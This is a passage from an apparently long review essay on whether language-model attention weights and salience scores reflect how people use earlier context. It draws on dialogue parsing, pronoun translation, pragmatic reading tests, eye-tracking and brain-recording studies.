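Ordinary BART does slightly worse than a rule that ignores the words. The best result without labels beats the rule by 0.4 points, which is four or five links out of roughly 1,100 in the test dialogues. With 50 labelled dialogues the gain is 2.5 points, which is more convincing, but the method still scores far below the trained parser. Support is also a questionable way to choose a head, because it is higher for concentrated attention whether or not the links are right. For example, a head that always attends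 strongly to the previous utterance would score well.

The method's trees can't represent all of the experts' links, because some links cross and some utterances respond to two others. On the 48 test dialogues without these complications, the previous-utterance rule scored 62.0, attention without labels 63.3, and attention with 50 labelled dialogues 68.1. These scores are the study's best evidence that some attention heads follow the structure of a conversation. With only 10 labelled dialogues, however, attention averaged 61.6 on this subset, slightly below the rule.

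### Why a recency baseline matters

More than half of the links in STAC join neighbouring utterances, so any score that declines with distance will agree with the experts fairly often. The simple rule has an F1 of 56.8, so an F1 of 57 for attention is little evidence that attention tracks the conversation. Salience scores also need to be compared with this rule.

Scoring the distant links separately also helps, because the rule finds none of them and they matter most for finding an early remark about somebody's diet. Li and colleagues' best model found 20% of the links between utterances that weren't neighbours, and 44% of the distant links it proposed were correct. Almost all the models failed on links longer than six utterances. In the four test dialogues with 23 to 30 utterances, attention did worse than the rule because it proposed too many false distant links.

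An accurate attention reading can still score low on distant links, because the model itself may make little use of older turns. *Can MLLMs Generalize to Multi-Party dialog?* (2025) randomly removed 30% of the context from conversations, always keeping the last two turns, and concluded that Llama 3 8B relies mainly on recent turns. The test is weak, because each older turn had a 70% chance of being kept and the paper measured how many words the model's reply shared with a reference reply. But if that conclusion is right, a faithful reading of the model would look much like the recency baseline and would differ from human annotations of distant links.

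Newer parsers score higher than the 73.8 in the table. *Improving Dialogue Discourse Parsing through Discourse-aware Utterance Clarification* (2025) lists a fine-tuned T5 model that scores 78.4 on STAC's links. *BeDiscovER* (2025) tests reasoning models on the same corpus by asking them for the links of each new utterance in turn. Both approaches measure whether a model can identify the links when asked, but a model could do this well and still fail to use the relevant utterance when it writes a reply.

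### Words that settle a pronoun

Reply links show which utterances belong together, but not which words a reader used. For *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) collected that information from 20 professional translators. In one example from subtitles, someone asks "Have we got her report?" and hears "Yes, it's in the infirmary already." The French translation of "it" must be "il" because "rapport" (report) is masculine. The translators chose between two French versions of such lines and highlighted the words they had found most useful, producing about 14,000 annotated examples.

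People's marks are an inconsistent standard. When translators saw the same example and context, they chose the same pronoun 91% of the time, but their highlighted words overlapped with an average F1 of only 0.52. Two translators may have used the same clue even if one highlighted "report" and the other "rapport". It would be unreasonable to expect an attention reading to match one translator much better than another translator does.

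Yin and colleagues then measured how much attention a translation model gave the highlighted words when it processed the pronoun. The model has an encoder that reads the English and a decoder that writes the French, and it received the five previous sentences in both languages. Spreading attention evenly would put 4% of the weight on the highlighted words. The best encoder head put 61% there. The best head for attention from the French to the English put 13% there, and the best head for attention within the French put 10%. These figures overstate the model's typical attention to the highlighted words, since they come from the best of many heads, apparently chosen on the same 1,000 examples.

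To see whether attention closer to the translators' marks would help, the researchers trained two more models with a penalty for attention that differed from those marks. One had the penalty from the start, and the other only after ordinary training. They then masked parts of the context and checked how often each model gave the correct French pronoun a higher probability than the wrong one (50% by chance).

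| Masked context | Ordinary model | Guided from the start | Guided after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Highlighted words | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| Random words (one in ten) | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Everything | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

Masking the highlighted words lowered the ordinary model's score by 7.4 points, while masking random words lowered it by 6.5. One of the model's heads gave most of its attention to the words that translators use, yet the model relied on those words only slightly more than on other words. That head's attention alone would therefore have given a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

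By contrast, masking the highlighted words lowered accuracy by 31.7 points in the model guided after ordinary training. Its accuracy was then well below its accuracy with no context at all, so the remaining words must have pushed it toward wrong answers. Perhaps it had learned to use the gender of any noun it found, and so used the wrong noun when the right one was hidden.

Training on the marks also helped when the models wrote their own translations. The F-measure for ambiguous pronouns rose from 0.36 to 0.42 with guidance from the start and to 0.48 with later guidance, but later guidance lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 33.5 to 32.3. Neither version was significantly better at choosing between the meanings of ambiguous words, for which translators rarely needed earlier sentences.

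### Right answers without the marked context

A translation model can often guess the right pronoun without using context. Sarti and colleagues selected 250 of these subtitle examples that depended on context, and fine-tuned several models to use it. The largest of their bilingual models produced the right pronoun in 83% of cases, but it needed the context in only 58%. In the other 25%, it gave the right pronoun even without the earlier sentences, typically because it defaults to the masculine. In those cases, an explanation that points to the masculine noun would match the translators' marks but would probably be wrong about what the model relied on.

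Grading explanations by human marks can also penalise a method for finding the cause of a model's error. In one passage, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence says that "they" travelled in a carriage. The model translated "they" as the feminine "elles", and Sarti and colleagues' method traced the choice to the market women. No translator would mark those words as the reason for the pronoun, but they may well be the reason for the model's mistake.

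Sarti and colleagues also compared attention and contrastive gradients with the human marks. The attention head that matched the marks best lost the most accuracy when the method had to find the context-dependent words instead of starting from the annotators' list. They suggest that a head chosen for one kind of ambiguity may not work for others. Gradients lost less accuracy, although the results varied a lot between examples.

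*Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Models Analysis And Evaluation Through Attention* (Dinarelli, Niaouri and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest mismatch between attention and performance. The researchers studied two systems that translate English into German, one that reads each earlier sentence separately and one that reads them all as one long text. Using a corpus that marks which expressions refer to the same thing, they checked whether a pronoun or other mention attended most, within an earlier sentence, to the expression it refers back to.

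| Measure | Separate sentences | One long text |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weight on the correct expression | 45.9% | 10.5% |
| Above-average weight on the correct expression | 88.8% | 51.0% |
| Correct pronoun on a separate test | 61.1% | **74.4%** |

The system with the less plausible attention was much better at pronouns. This mismatch may be partly because the system also had access to the earlier German sentences, and partly because Dinarelli and colleagues averaged all the heads in its last layer, which can hide a single head that links a pronoun to the word it refers to. German also doesn't always require that link, because "they" is "sie" whatever the gender of the people. In one passage, this system translated "it" correctly three times without noticeable attention to the word the pronoun referred to.

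Dinarelli and colleagues nevertheless side with those who regard attention as a plausible explanation, and some of their examples support this view. In a text about malaria, the same system attended to "drug" when "it" meant the parasite, and wrote the neuter "es", which agrees with the German word for the drug but not the one for the parasite. The attention suggests that "drug" led to the error, and removing the word would test this.

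In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) changed the attention scores between pronouns and the words that could determine them. Some heads attended to the right words without affecting the model's choice of pronoun. Others affected the choice but attended to those words too weakly, and fine-tuning the most promising ones raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. A head's agreement with human judgement is therefore only a reason to test whether the head matters. The *ICE* experiments similarly found that, for whole explanations, overlap with the words people marked did not predict faithfulness.

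### Taking the story away from people and models

Removing context tests whether people need it without relying on what they think they used. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to nonliteral language. In one item, two children fight in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." Readers choose what he meant from several options, including the literal one, that he enjoys the fighting. After 374 people had answered such questions with the opening story, the researchers gave 30 people and three models the same questions without it.

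Accuracy fell most for irony, followed by white lies and by evasive replies, such as praising the coffee when asked about last night's companion. It fell less for indirect requests and metaphors. This order makes sense because "it is so pleasant here" could be sincere, whereas people commonly use "I am getting cold" as a request whatever the situation. The order was similar for people and for the three models, Tk-Instruct (11 billion parameters), Flan-T5 (3 billion) and OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

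The similarity is encouraging, but it is based on only five kinds of language, and two random orderings of five items have the same top three, in any order, one time in ten. The answer options also restore some of the missing story. For example, a reader can learn that the children are fighting from an option that mentions it.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues kept the stories but shuffled their sentences, or even all their words. The models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphors. They may have needed only a few telling words, such as "fighting", without understanding what happened. Hu and colleagues expect scrambled words to confuse people but didn't test this. Removing a whole story can therefore lower people's and models' scores equally even if they use the story differently. Removing one sentence at a time would be more informative.

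### What newer models have changed

The three models in that experiment are now several generations old. Later studies with newer models mostly change the context in other ways, and their results are mixed.

*Discourse Sensitivity in Attraction Effects* (Kim and Davis, 2025) tested whether 25 models distinguish main points from side remarks as people do. In "The waitress who sat near the girls were unhappy", the plural "girls" makes the wrong verb, "were", seem more acceptable. An earlier experiment found that this effect disappears in people when commas turn "who sat near the girls" into an aside. The effect remains when the plural noun is the topic of the sentence and the aside contains the wrong verb, as in "The musicians, who the reviewer praise highly, will win a Grammy".

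A model with human-like sensitivity should show both patterns and be unaffected by the extra noun when the verb is correct. Every model failed the last of these three tests. Four models passed the strict form of the first two, and none of the four had more than 2.7 billion parameters. Every instruction-tuned model failed the test with the waitress.

Kim and Davis suggest that training on dialogue helps more than model size. The results are too irregular to confirm this, since GPT-Neo passed both tests with 125 million and with 2.7 billion parameters but failed one with 1.3 billion. The study also removes no context. It shows that models and people treat side information differently in one grammatical construction, but not which turns of a conversation they rely on.

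*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 313 people with 25 recent models in four languages on sentences containing "if". People often take "if" to mean "only if", depending on the situation. Most models either kept to the literal meaning or read "only if" into every sentence. Newer models are therefore still less sensitive to context than people, at least for this kind of inference.

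*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) is the closest newer counterpart to Hu and colleagues' experiment, and uses pictures. People and models had to work out which abstract figure a description referred to. The descriptions came from games in which players had gradually developed their own names for the figures. The models did only slightly better than chance and much worse than people without the earlier rounds, but quickly reached about 80% accuracy when given them. Rounds from a different game didn't help as much, so the models were using the content of the history and not just its format.

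Shuffling the earlier rounds made both people and models less accurate. Models did better when the rounds were reversed than when they were shuffled, but people did not. People and models also tended to have difficulty with different descriptions. These results came from changing the same context for both groups, and comparing attention with human marks could not have revealed them.

### Matching the removal

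The translation data allow a rough comparison of this kind for conversation. Yin and colleagues asked translators to mark context and also varied how much of it the translators saw. The masking results show how the ordinary model did under similar conditions. This table gives the percentage of correct pronouns.

| Available context | Translators | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 95.9 | 82.5 |
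| English only | 90.6 | 70.6 |
| French only | 93.0 | 65.5 |
| None | 78.4 | 65.3 |

Without any context, the translators and the model both lost about 17 points of accuracy. The translators did better with only the French context than with only the English, but the French alone barely helped the model. Adding the French to the English raised the model's accuracy from 70.6% to 82.5%. The model may have needed the English to find what "it" referred to and the French to find the gender.

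The comparison also depends on whether it is made in percentage points or in odds. Context raises the translators' odds of being right from 3.6 to 23.4, a factor of 6.4, and the model's from 1.9 to 4.7, a factor of 2.5. Equal losses in percentage points can thus correspond to quite different amounts of reliance, especially when one side's accuracy is close to 100%.

The comparison is only approximate. In the rows with one language, translators saw one earlier sentence, while the model had five. The examples also differed, and the translators saw shorter texts instead of masked ones. A matched experiment like the one for repeated phrases, where people and a model predict the same word from the same edited dialogue, would remove these differences. It would measure how the edits change performance for both, without assuming that an attention weight corresponds to something in a reader's head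 or that translators know which words influenced them. The earlier tests removed turns only for models, so they can't show whether people need the same turns.

Small differences in presentation can confound a comparison between contexts. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models use long real conversations, compares replies based on the latest three messages with replies based on the messages recorded as necessary. The latest messages appear under the heading "Recent conversation" and the necessary ones under "Relevant memories". In a control with identical messages, changing the heading alone shifted the model's use of memory by 10 to 14 points, so part of any difference between the two conditions could come from the heading.

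Judging replies also needs care, because a conversation rarely has just one acceptable next turn. Wallbridge, Bell and Lai (2023), in *Do dialogue representations align with perception?*, had people rate the plausibility of ten candidate replies to each of ten excerpts from phone conversations. The real reply had the highest average rating in seven excerpts. A BERT model trained to pick replies chose the real one in nine, and people got the remaining one right. In two of the three excerpts that people got wrong, they preferred an all-purpose reply such as "mhm".

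Ratings of every candidate contain more information than a count of right answers. The BERT model's scores correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings. TurnGPT, the left-to-right model from the earlier removal tests, reached 0.46 at best and put the real reply first in only three or four excerpts. Wallbridge and colleagues used these ratings to compare overall judgements, but the task would also suit matched removal, with people and models rating whole replies instead of predicting words. In the grill conversation, researchers could measure how much hiding turn 1 lowers the plausibility of "Right, you don't eat meat" relative to hiding turn 6, and check whether the effect is about the same for people and the model.

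## Comparing attention weights with reading times and brain activity

Marking context and rating replies both depend on people's judgement of what matters. An eye tracker records where people look and for how long, and a brain scanner records activity while they read or listen, without asking them anything. To compare such a measure with a model, researchers usually take three steps:

1. Give the model the same text and extract one or more numbers for each word, such as attention weights or salience scores.
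2. Use part of the data to fit a regression that predicts the human measure from these numbers.
3. Apply the regression to the rest of the data and correlate its predictions with the actual measurements.

With *K* attention weights per word, the regression for reading times is

predicted time = *b*₀ + *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*a*ₖ

where each *a* is a weight from one head and the regression chooses the coefficients *b*. A correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual times means that the predictions explain a quarter of the variation, and 0.3 means that they explain 9%.

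Most of this evidence comes from people who read passages or listened to stories. They weren't replying to anyone and had no earlier turns of their own to remember, so the evidence applies only indirectly to dialogue.

### Attention in a reader and in a transformer

Psychologists treat eye movements as a visible form of attention. Lindsay explains that only the fovea, a small area of the retina, provides high-resolution vision, so choosing where to point it means deciding how to use a limited resource. People can also attend to something without moving their eyes, which an eye tracker can't detect.

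A reader who spends half a second looking at "steak" can't spend that half second looking at "meat". An attention head doesn't have this limit. A larger weight on "meat" leaves less for other words, but the head still computes a score for every available word, and the other heads in its layer do the same in parallel.

"Salience" also has two meanings. In vision research, part of an image is salient if it attracts the eye automatically, for example through contrast or motion. The shared vocabulary is therefore no reason to expect the human and model measures to agree.

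Reading time isn't a pure measure of reliance either. People look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to predict, so a long look may show only that a word was difficult.

### Reading to answer a question

*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attention weights predict how long people look at each word when they read for a purpose. The study used 800 passages from English exams for Chinese high-school students. For each question, 25 Chinese university students read the question, then the passage, and chose one of four answers. They earned less if they took longer, and read 457 words a minute, almost twice the normal speed of native readers.

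The models were BERT and two closely related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa. They evaluate a possible answer using the vector of a special token that collects information from the whole text. Each model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so this token gives each word of the passage 144 attention weights. The table shows how well these weights and some simpler measures predicted reading times.

| Predictor | Correlation with reading time |
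|---|---|
| One attention weight per word, from an older recurrent network | About 0.1 |
| Similarity to the words of the question | About 0.2 |
| 144 weights from untrained transformers | About 0.3 |
| 144 weights from pre-trained transformers | About 0.5 |
| Plain average of the 144 weights, after training on the questions | 0.3 |

Training the transformers to answer the questions further improved the 144-weight prediction for questions about details, but not for questions about a passage as a whole, such as its theme or purpose.

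Zou and colleagues conclude that readers distribute their attention to suit the task, and that models trained on the same task arrive at a similar distribution. Two further results support this. The students' first look at a word depended mainly on the word itself, while its relevance to the question affected how often they returned to it. Similarly, the models' lower layers responded to properties of the words, while the upper layers responded to relevance only after training on the questions. When another group read passages without knowing the question, the trained models lost their advantage.

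The models' scores on the exam questions fit this conclusion less well. Pre-trained transformers answered only 37% correctly, where guessing gives 25%, yet their attention weights already correlated with reading times at about 0.5. The recurrent network answered 48% correctly, but the correlation for its weights was only 0.1. A model can therefore predict reading times fairly well without being good at the readers' task. Part of the gap in correlation may come from the number of weights, since the regression could use 144 for each transformer but only one for the recurrent network.

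The result for untrained transformers is the most revealing, because their attention weights cannot reflect anything learned about language. Zou and colleagues describe one way that the design alone can produce a match. The software splits long words into several tokens, so a long word gets more total attention even if every token has the same weight, and people also look longer at long words. Position may also contribute, since an untrained transformer still receives each word's place in the text, and the students spent more time near the beginning of a passage.

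But simple properties don't explain the whole fit. After the researchers removed the effects of word length, frequency, predictability and position on the screen, the transformers' weights still predicted the remaining variation with a correlation of about 0.3. Another group of people had marked the words that mattered for each question. Removing the effect of those marks as well lowered the correlation to about 0.2, which means the weights explained about 4% of the variation that was left.

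Other studies disagree about how closely attention matches human reading. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), a review, reports that some examine early layers and others the final layer, and that they measure agreement in different ways. Zou and colleagues suggest that some of the conflict arises because the last layer of a trained model mostly reflects the task, whereas the task had only a weak effect on native readers in their experiments. A study comparing the last layer with native readers might well find no match.

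### Looking back at earlier words

Backward eye movements match attention more closely than total reading time does, because they link a later word to an earlier one, while total reading time gives only one number per word. Nastase (2025) reports in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain* that these movements make up 15 to 25% of all eye movements in reading, but notes that researchers don't fully understand their role in comprehension.

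Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, used recordings of about 50 native English speakers reading five science articles in a brain scanner. For each pair of words in a sentence, they counted how often a reader's eyes jumped back from the later word to the earlier one. They then predicted these counts from a model's attention between the same two words, one layer at a time, with each head as a predictor.

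Attention in larger models matched the readers more closely, from GPT-2 up to a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. Instruction tuning made no difference to the match, including in Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned on conversations between users and ChatGPT, although it noticeably changed the 13-billion-parameter model's attention, especially in the upper layers. The readers were looking at science articles, so dialogue training might still improve the match on dialogue.

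Larger models also give the regression more predictors. Each layer has 12 heads in the smallest GPT-2 and 64 in the largest LLaMA. Nastase replies that the researchers tested the models on text left out of the fitting, and that the effect of size persists when larger models are reduced to the same number of dimensions. But he cites two earlier studies for the second point, and Gao and colleagues report no such test for attention heads. A simple test would be to draw 12 heads at random from each model and repeat the regression.

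Before fitting, the researchers also subtracted "trivial patterns" from the attention weights, such as attention to the first word of a sentence or to the previous word. They found no similar patterns in the eye movements. The subtraction makes sense for comparing models, but the fit then describes the adjusted weights rather than the original ones. With the original weights, larger models still matched brain activity better overall, but the difference was no longer significant in two comparisons between neighbouring LLaMA sizes.

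*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) used the same recordings for a stricter test, in which a regression had to predict eye movements for a whole article left out of its training data. The study compared three language models with versions further trained on images, and gave both versions only text.

| Model pair | Backward eye movements | Brain activity |
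|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Image-trained version fits better | Practically equal |
| DeepSeek | Image-trained version fits better | Practically equal |
| Mistral and Idefics2 | No significant difference | Practically equal |

A model that better predicts eye movements therefore needn't be better overall at predicting brain activity, so calling one model more human-like than another means little without specifying the measure. For the first two pairs, the image-trained version's predictions of brain activity did improve relative to the other version's on sentences with more visual content, but this effect accounted for only 2 to 3% of the variation between sentences.

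The main limitation of these studies for dialogue is that readers and models saw only one sentence of about ten words at a time. The studies can show whether readers look back from "it" to a noun in the same sentence, but not whether a reader who reaches "I'll eat before I come" looks back six turns to "I've stopped eating meat".

### Brain activity during stories

Studies of brain activity cover longer stretches of text. Most use fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. In *Attention weights accurately predict language representations in the brain*, Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2022) gave BERT and GPT-2 the stories that people had read in a scanner. The models' attention weights predicted activity in much of the frontal and temporal cortex.

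Attention weights could predict brain activity well because of the words alone, since "steak" and "the" affect both the brain and the model differently in any context. Lamarre and colleagues therefore compared attention weights with two kinds of embedding, one that represents a word in isolation and one that includes its context. In most of the brain areas that attention weights predicted, they did better than the isolated-word embeddings, and in some they did better than the contextual ones. The middle layers gave the best predictions. This is the most direct evidence that attention weights are related to how people process text, but it comes from only six people.

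Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, used each attention head's output instead of its attention weights. The output, 64 numbers per head in BERT, reflects both which parts of the context the head attended to and what information it took from them. They used these outputs to predict the brain activity of 63 people listening to stories, giving BERT roughly the last 30 seconds of the story at each point.

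The head outputs predicted brain activity about as well as BERT's full contextual embeddings. In most language areas, both did better than labels for parts of speech and grammatical relations. The researchers also reduced each output to its length, which shows how active a head is but not what it passes on. These lengths predicted activity better than embeddings of isolated words in the temporal lobe, but worse in the angular gyrus, which researchers associate with meaning.

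Brain regions also differed in which heads predicted them. Heads that look further back had more influence on the predictions for prefrontal and left anterior temporal areas. Look-back distance had a correlation of 0.65 with one of the main patterns across regions. Shuffling the regression's coefficients between heads in the same layer reduced the strongest such correlation to 0.26, so the pattern depends on how computation is divided among BERT's heads. A quarter of the heads looked back more than 30 tokens on average, roughly the length of the last four turns of the grill conversation.

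Salience has been tested less convincingly. In *Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning*, Russo, Ciarlo and colleagues (2022) scanned 27 Italians listening to a 12-minute story and to the same recording played backwards. To measure salience, they computed gradient times input with an Italian version of GPT-2, using between 15 and 90 seconds of earlier text. They also computed surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is high for unexpected words.

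Surprisal explained activity in several language areas at every context length. Salience did so only with longer contexts, in the left superior and middle temporal gyri. Russo and colleagues take this as a sign that salience captures the importance of wider context. They may be right, but the small model predicted the story slightly worse at the longer context lengths where salience began to match brain activity. Its average surprisal rose from 3.7 with 30 seconds of text to 4.0 with 90 seconds. Russo and colleagues also used unsigned scores and rescaled them to a fixed total, so the scores can be diluted as the window grows. The finding would be stronger if salience also predicted activity in listeners whose data were not used in the fitting.

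### Brain recordings from natural conversation

Two studies recorded people in unscripted conversation and compared their brain activity with a model's contextual embeddings, rather than with attention weights or salience. *Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context* points out that these embeddings mix information about the word itself, including how common it is, with information from the words before it. A match between brain activity and an embedding therefore doesn't show whether any earlier turn mattered, or which one.

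In *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025) recorded the brain activity of eight Japanese speakers, who each talked with an experimenter for about three hours in a scanner. They gave a GPT model between 1 and 32 seconds of preceding speech and checked which length predicted brain activity best. The best length was 1 to 4 seconds for activity specific to speaking and 16 to 32 seconds for activity specific to listening.

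This resembles a removal test, except that only the model lost context, while the participants always had the whole conversation. The result suggests that listeners' brains carry information from several turns back, but it doesn't show how much less the listeners would have understood without those turns. The design also separated what each participant said from what they heard. When the researchers gave the model both sides as one text, as a chatbot receives them, the predictions became slightly worse.

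Cai, Hadjinicolaou and colleagues (2024), in *Natural language processing models reveal neural dynamics of human conversation*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of 14 epilepsy patients as they chatted with an experimenter for about an hour. Activity at many electrodes correlated with GPT-2's embeddings. Where the correlation was significant, it averaged 0.12 for speaking and 0.10 for listening, compared with 0.02 when the researchers shuffled the brain data across words. Correlations of this size explain only about 1% of the variation in brain activity.

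Cai and colleagues selected the pairs of brain signal and model unit that correlated significantly in natural conversation. Four of the patients also listened to set sentences and repeated them, and the correlations fell from 0.13 to 0.09 for speaking and from 0.11 to 0.07 for listening. Cai and colleagues conclude that the signals are specific to conversation. However, some of the selected pairs will have scored high partly by luck, so their average would probably fall in any second test. Selecting the pairs in one half of the conversation and measuring them in the other half would show the size of this effect.

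### From prediction to shared mechanism

It is tempting to conclude from a good fit that the model and the reader process text in the same way. The regression itself is one reason for doubt, because it can combine heads that look nothing like a reader. Here are invented weights from two heads for four words of turn 1, along with the time a reader spends on each word:

| Word | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average weight | Reading time (ms) |
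|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 200 |
| "stopped" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 350 |
| "eating" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 250 |
| "meat" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 400 |

The formula 300 + 500 × head 1 − 500 × head 2 predicts every reading time exactly. Yet on average the model attends most to "I've", where the reader spends the least time, and least to "meat", where the reader spends the most. This is possible because head 2 has a negative coefficient, so the more it attends to a word, the shorter the predicted reading time.

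Testing on new text would expose a formula that worked by chance on four words, but it wouldn't remove this problem. If head 2 always attends to words that readers pass over quickly, its negative coefficient will work on new text too. Researchers who want to claim that attention resembles reading should therefore also report the plain average, as Zou and colleagues did, or choose the heads before they look at the human data.

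How researchers split the data into training and test sets also matters. Neighbouring sentences in a passage produce similar brain activity, so if sentences are assigned at random, many test sentences will have a close neighbour in the training set. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) tested random assignment on a widely used dataset, using a predictor that contained no linguistic information, only which moments belonged to the same passage and how close together they were. This predictor beat GPT2-XL in both experiments. When the researchers kept neighbouring sentences together instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the rankings under the two methods. These tests used embeddings, but random assignment could also inflate the scores of attention weights. Wu and colleagues' method of leaving out a whole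 article protects against this much better.

Even a prediction that holds after all these controls is still a correlation between two outcomes. Kumar and colleagues say that the head outputs are not a mechanistic model of how the cortex processes language. Zou and colleagues claim a shared goal rather than a shared mechanism, and accept that other algorithms might solve the same task without human-like attention.

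These comparisons also don't test reliance. A head's weights could predict eye movements well without affecting the model's output, just as some heads in translation models attend to the right noun without influencing the pronoun. Researchers could connect the two by adding eye tracking to a matched removal test. If replacing turn 1 with "I've stopped buying records" made readers spend longer on "I'll eat before I come" or look back more often, that would be evidence that they normally use turn 1. The same replacement would show whether the heads that best predict the eye movements are involved in the change in the model's probabilities.
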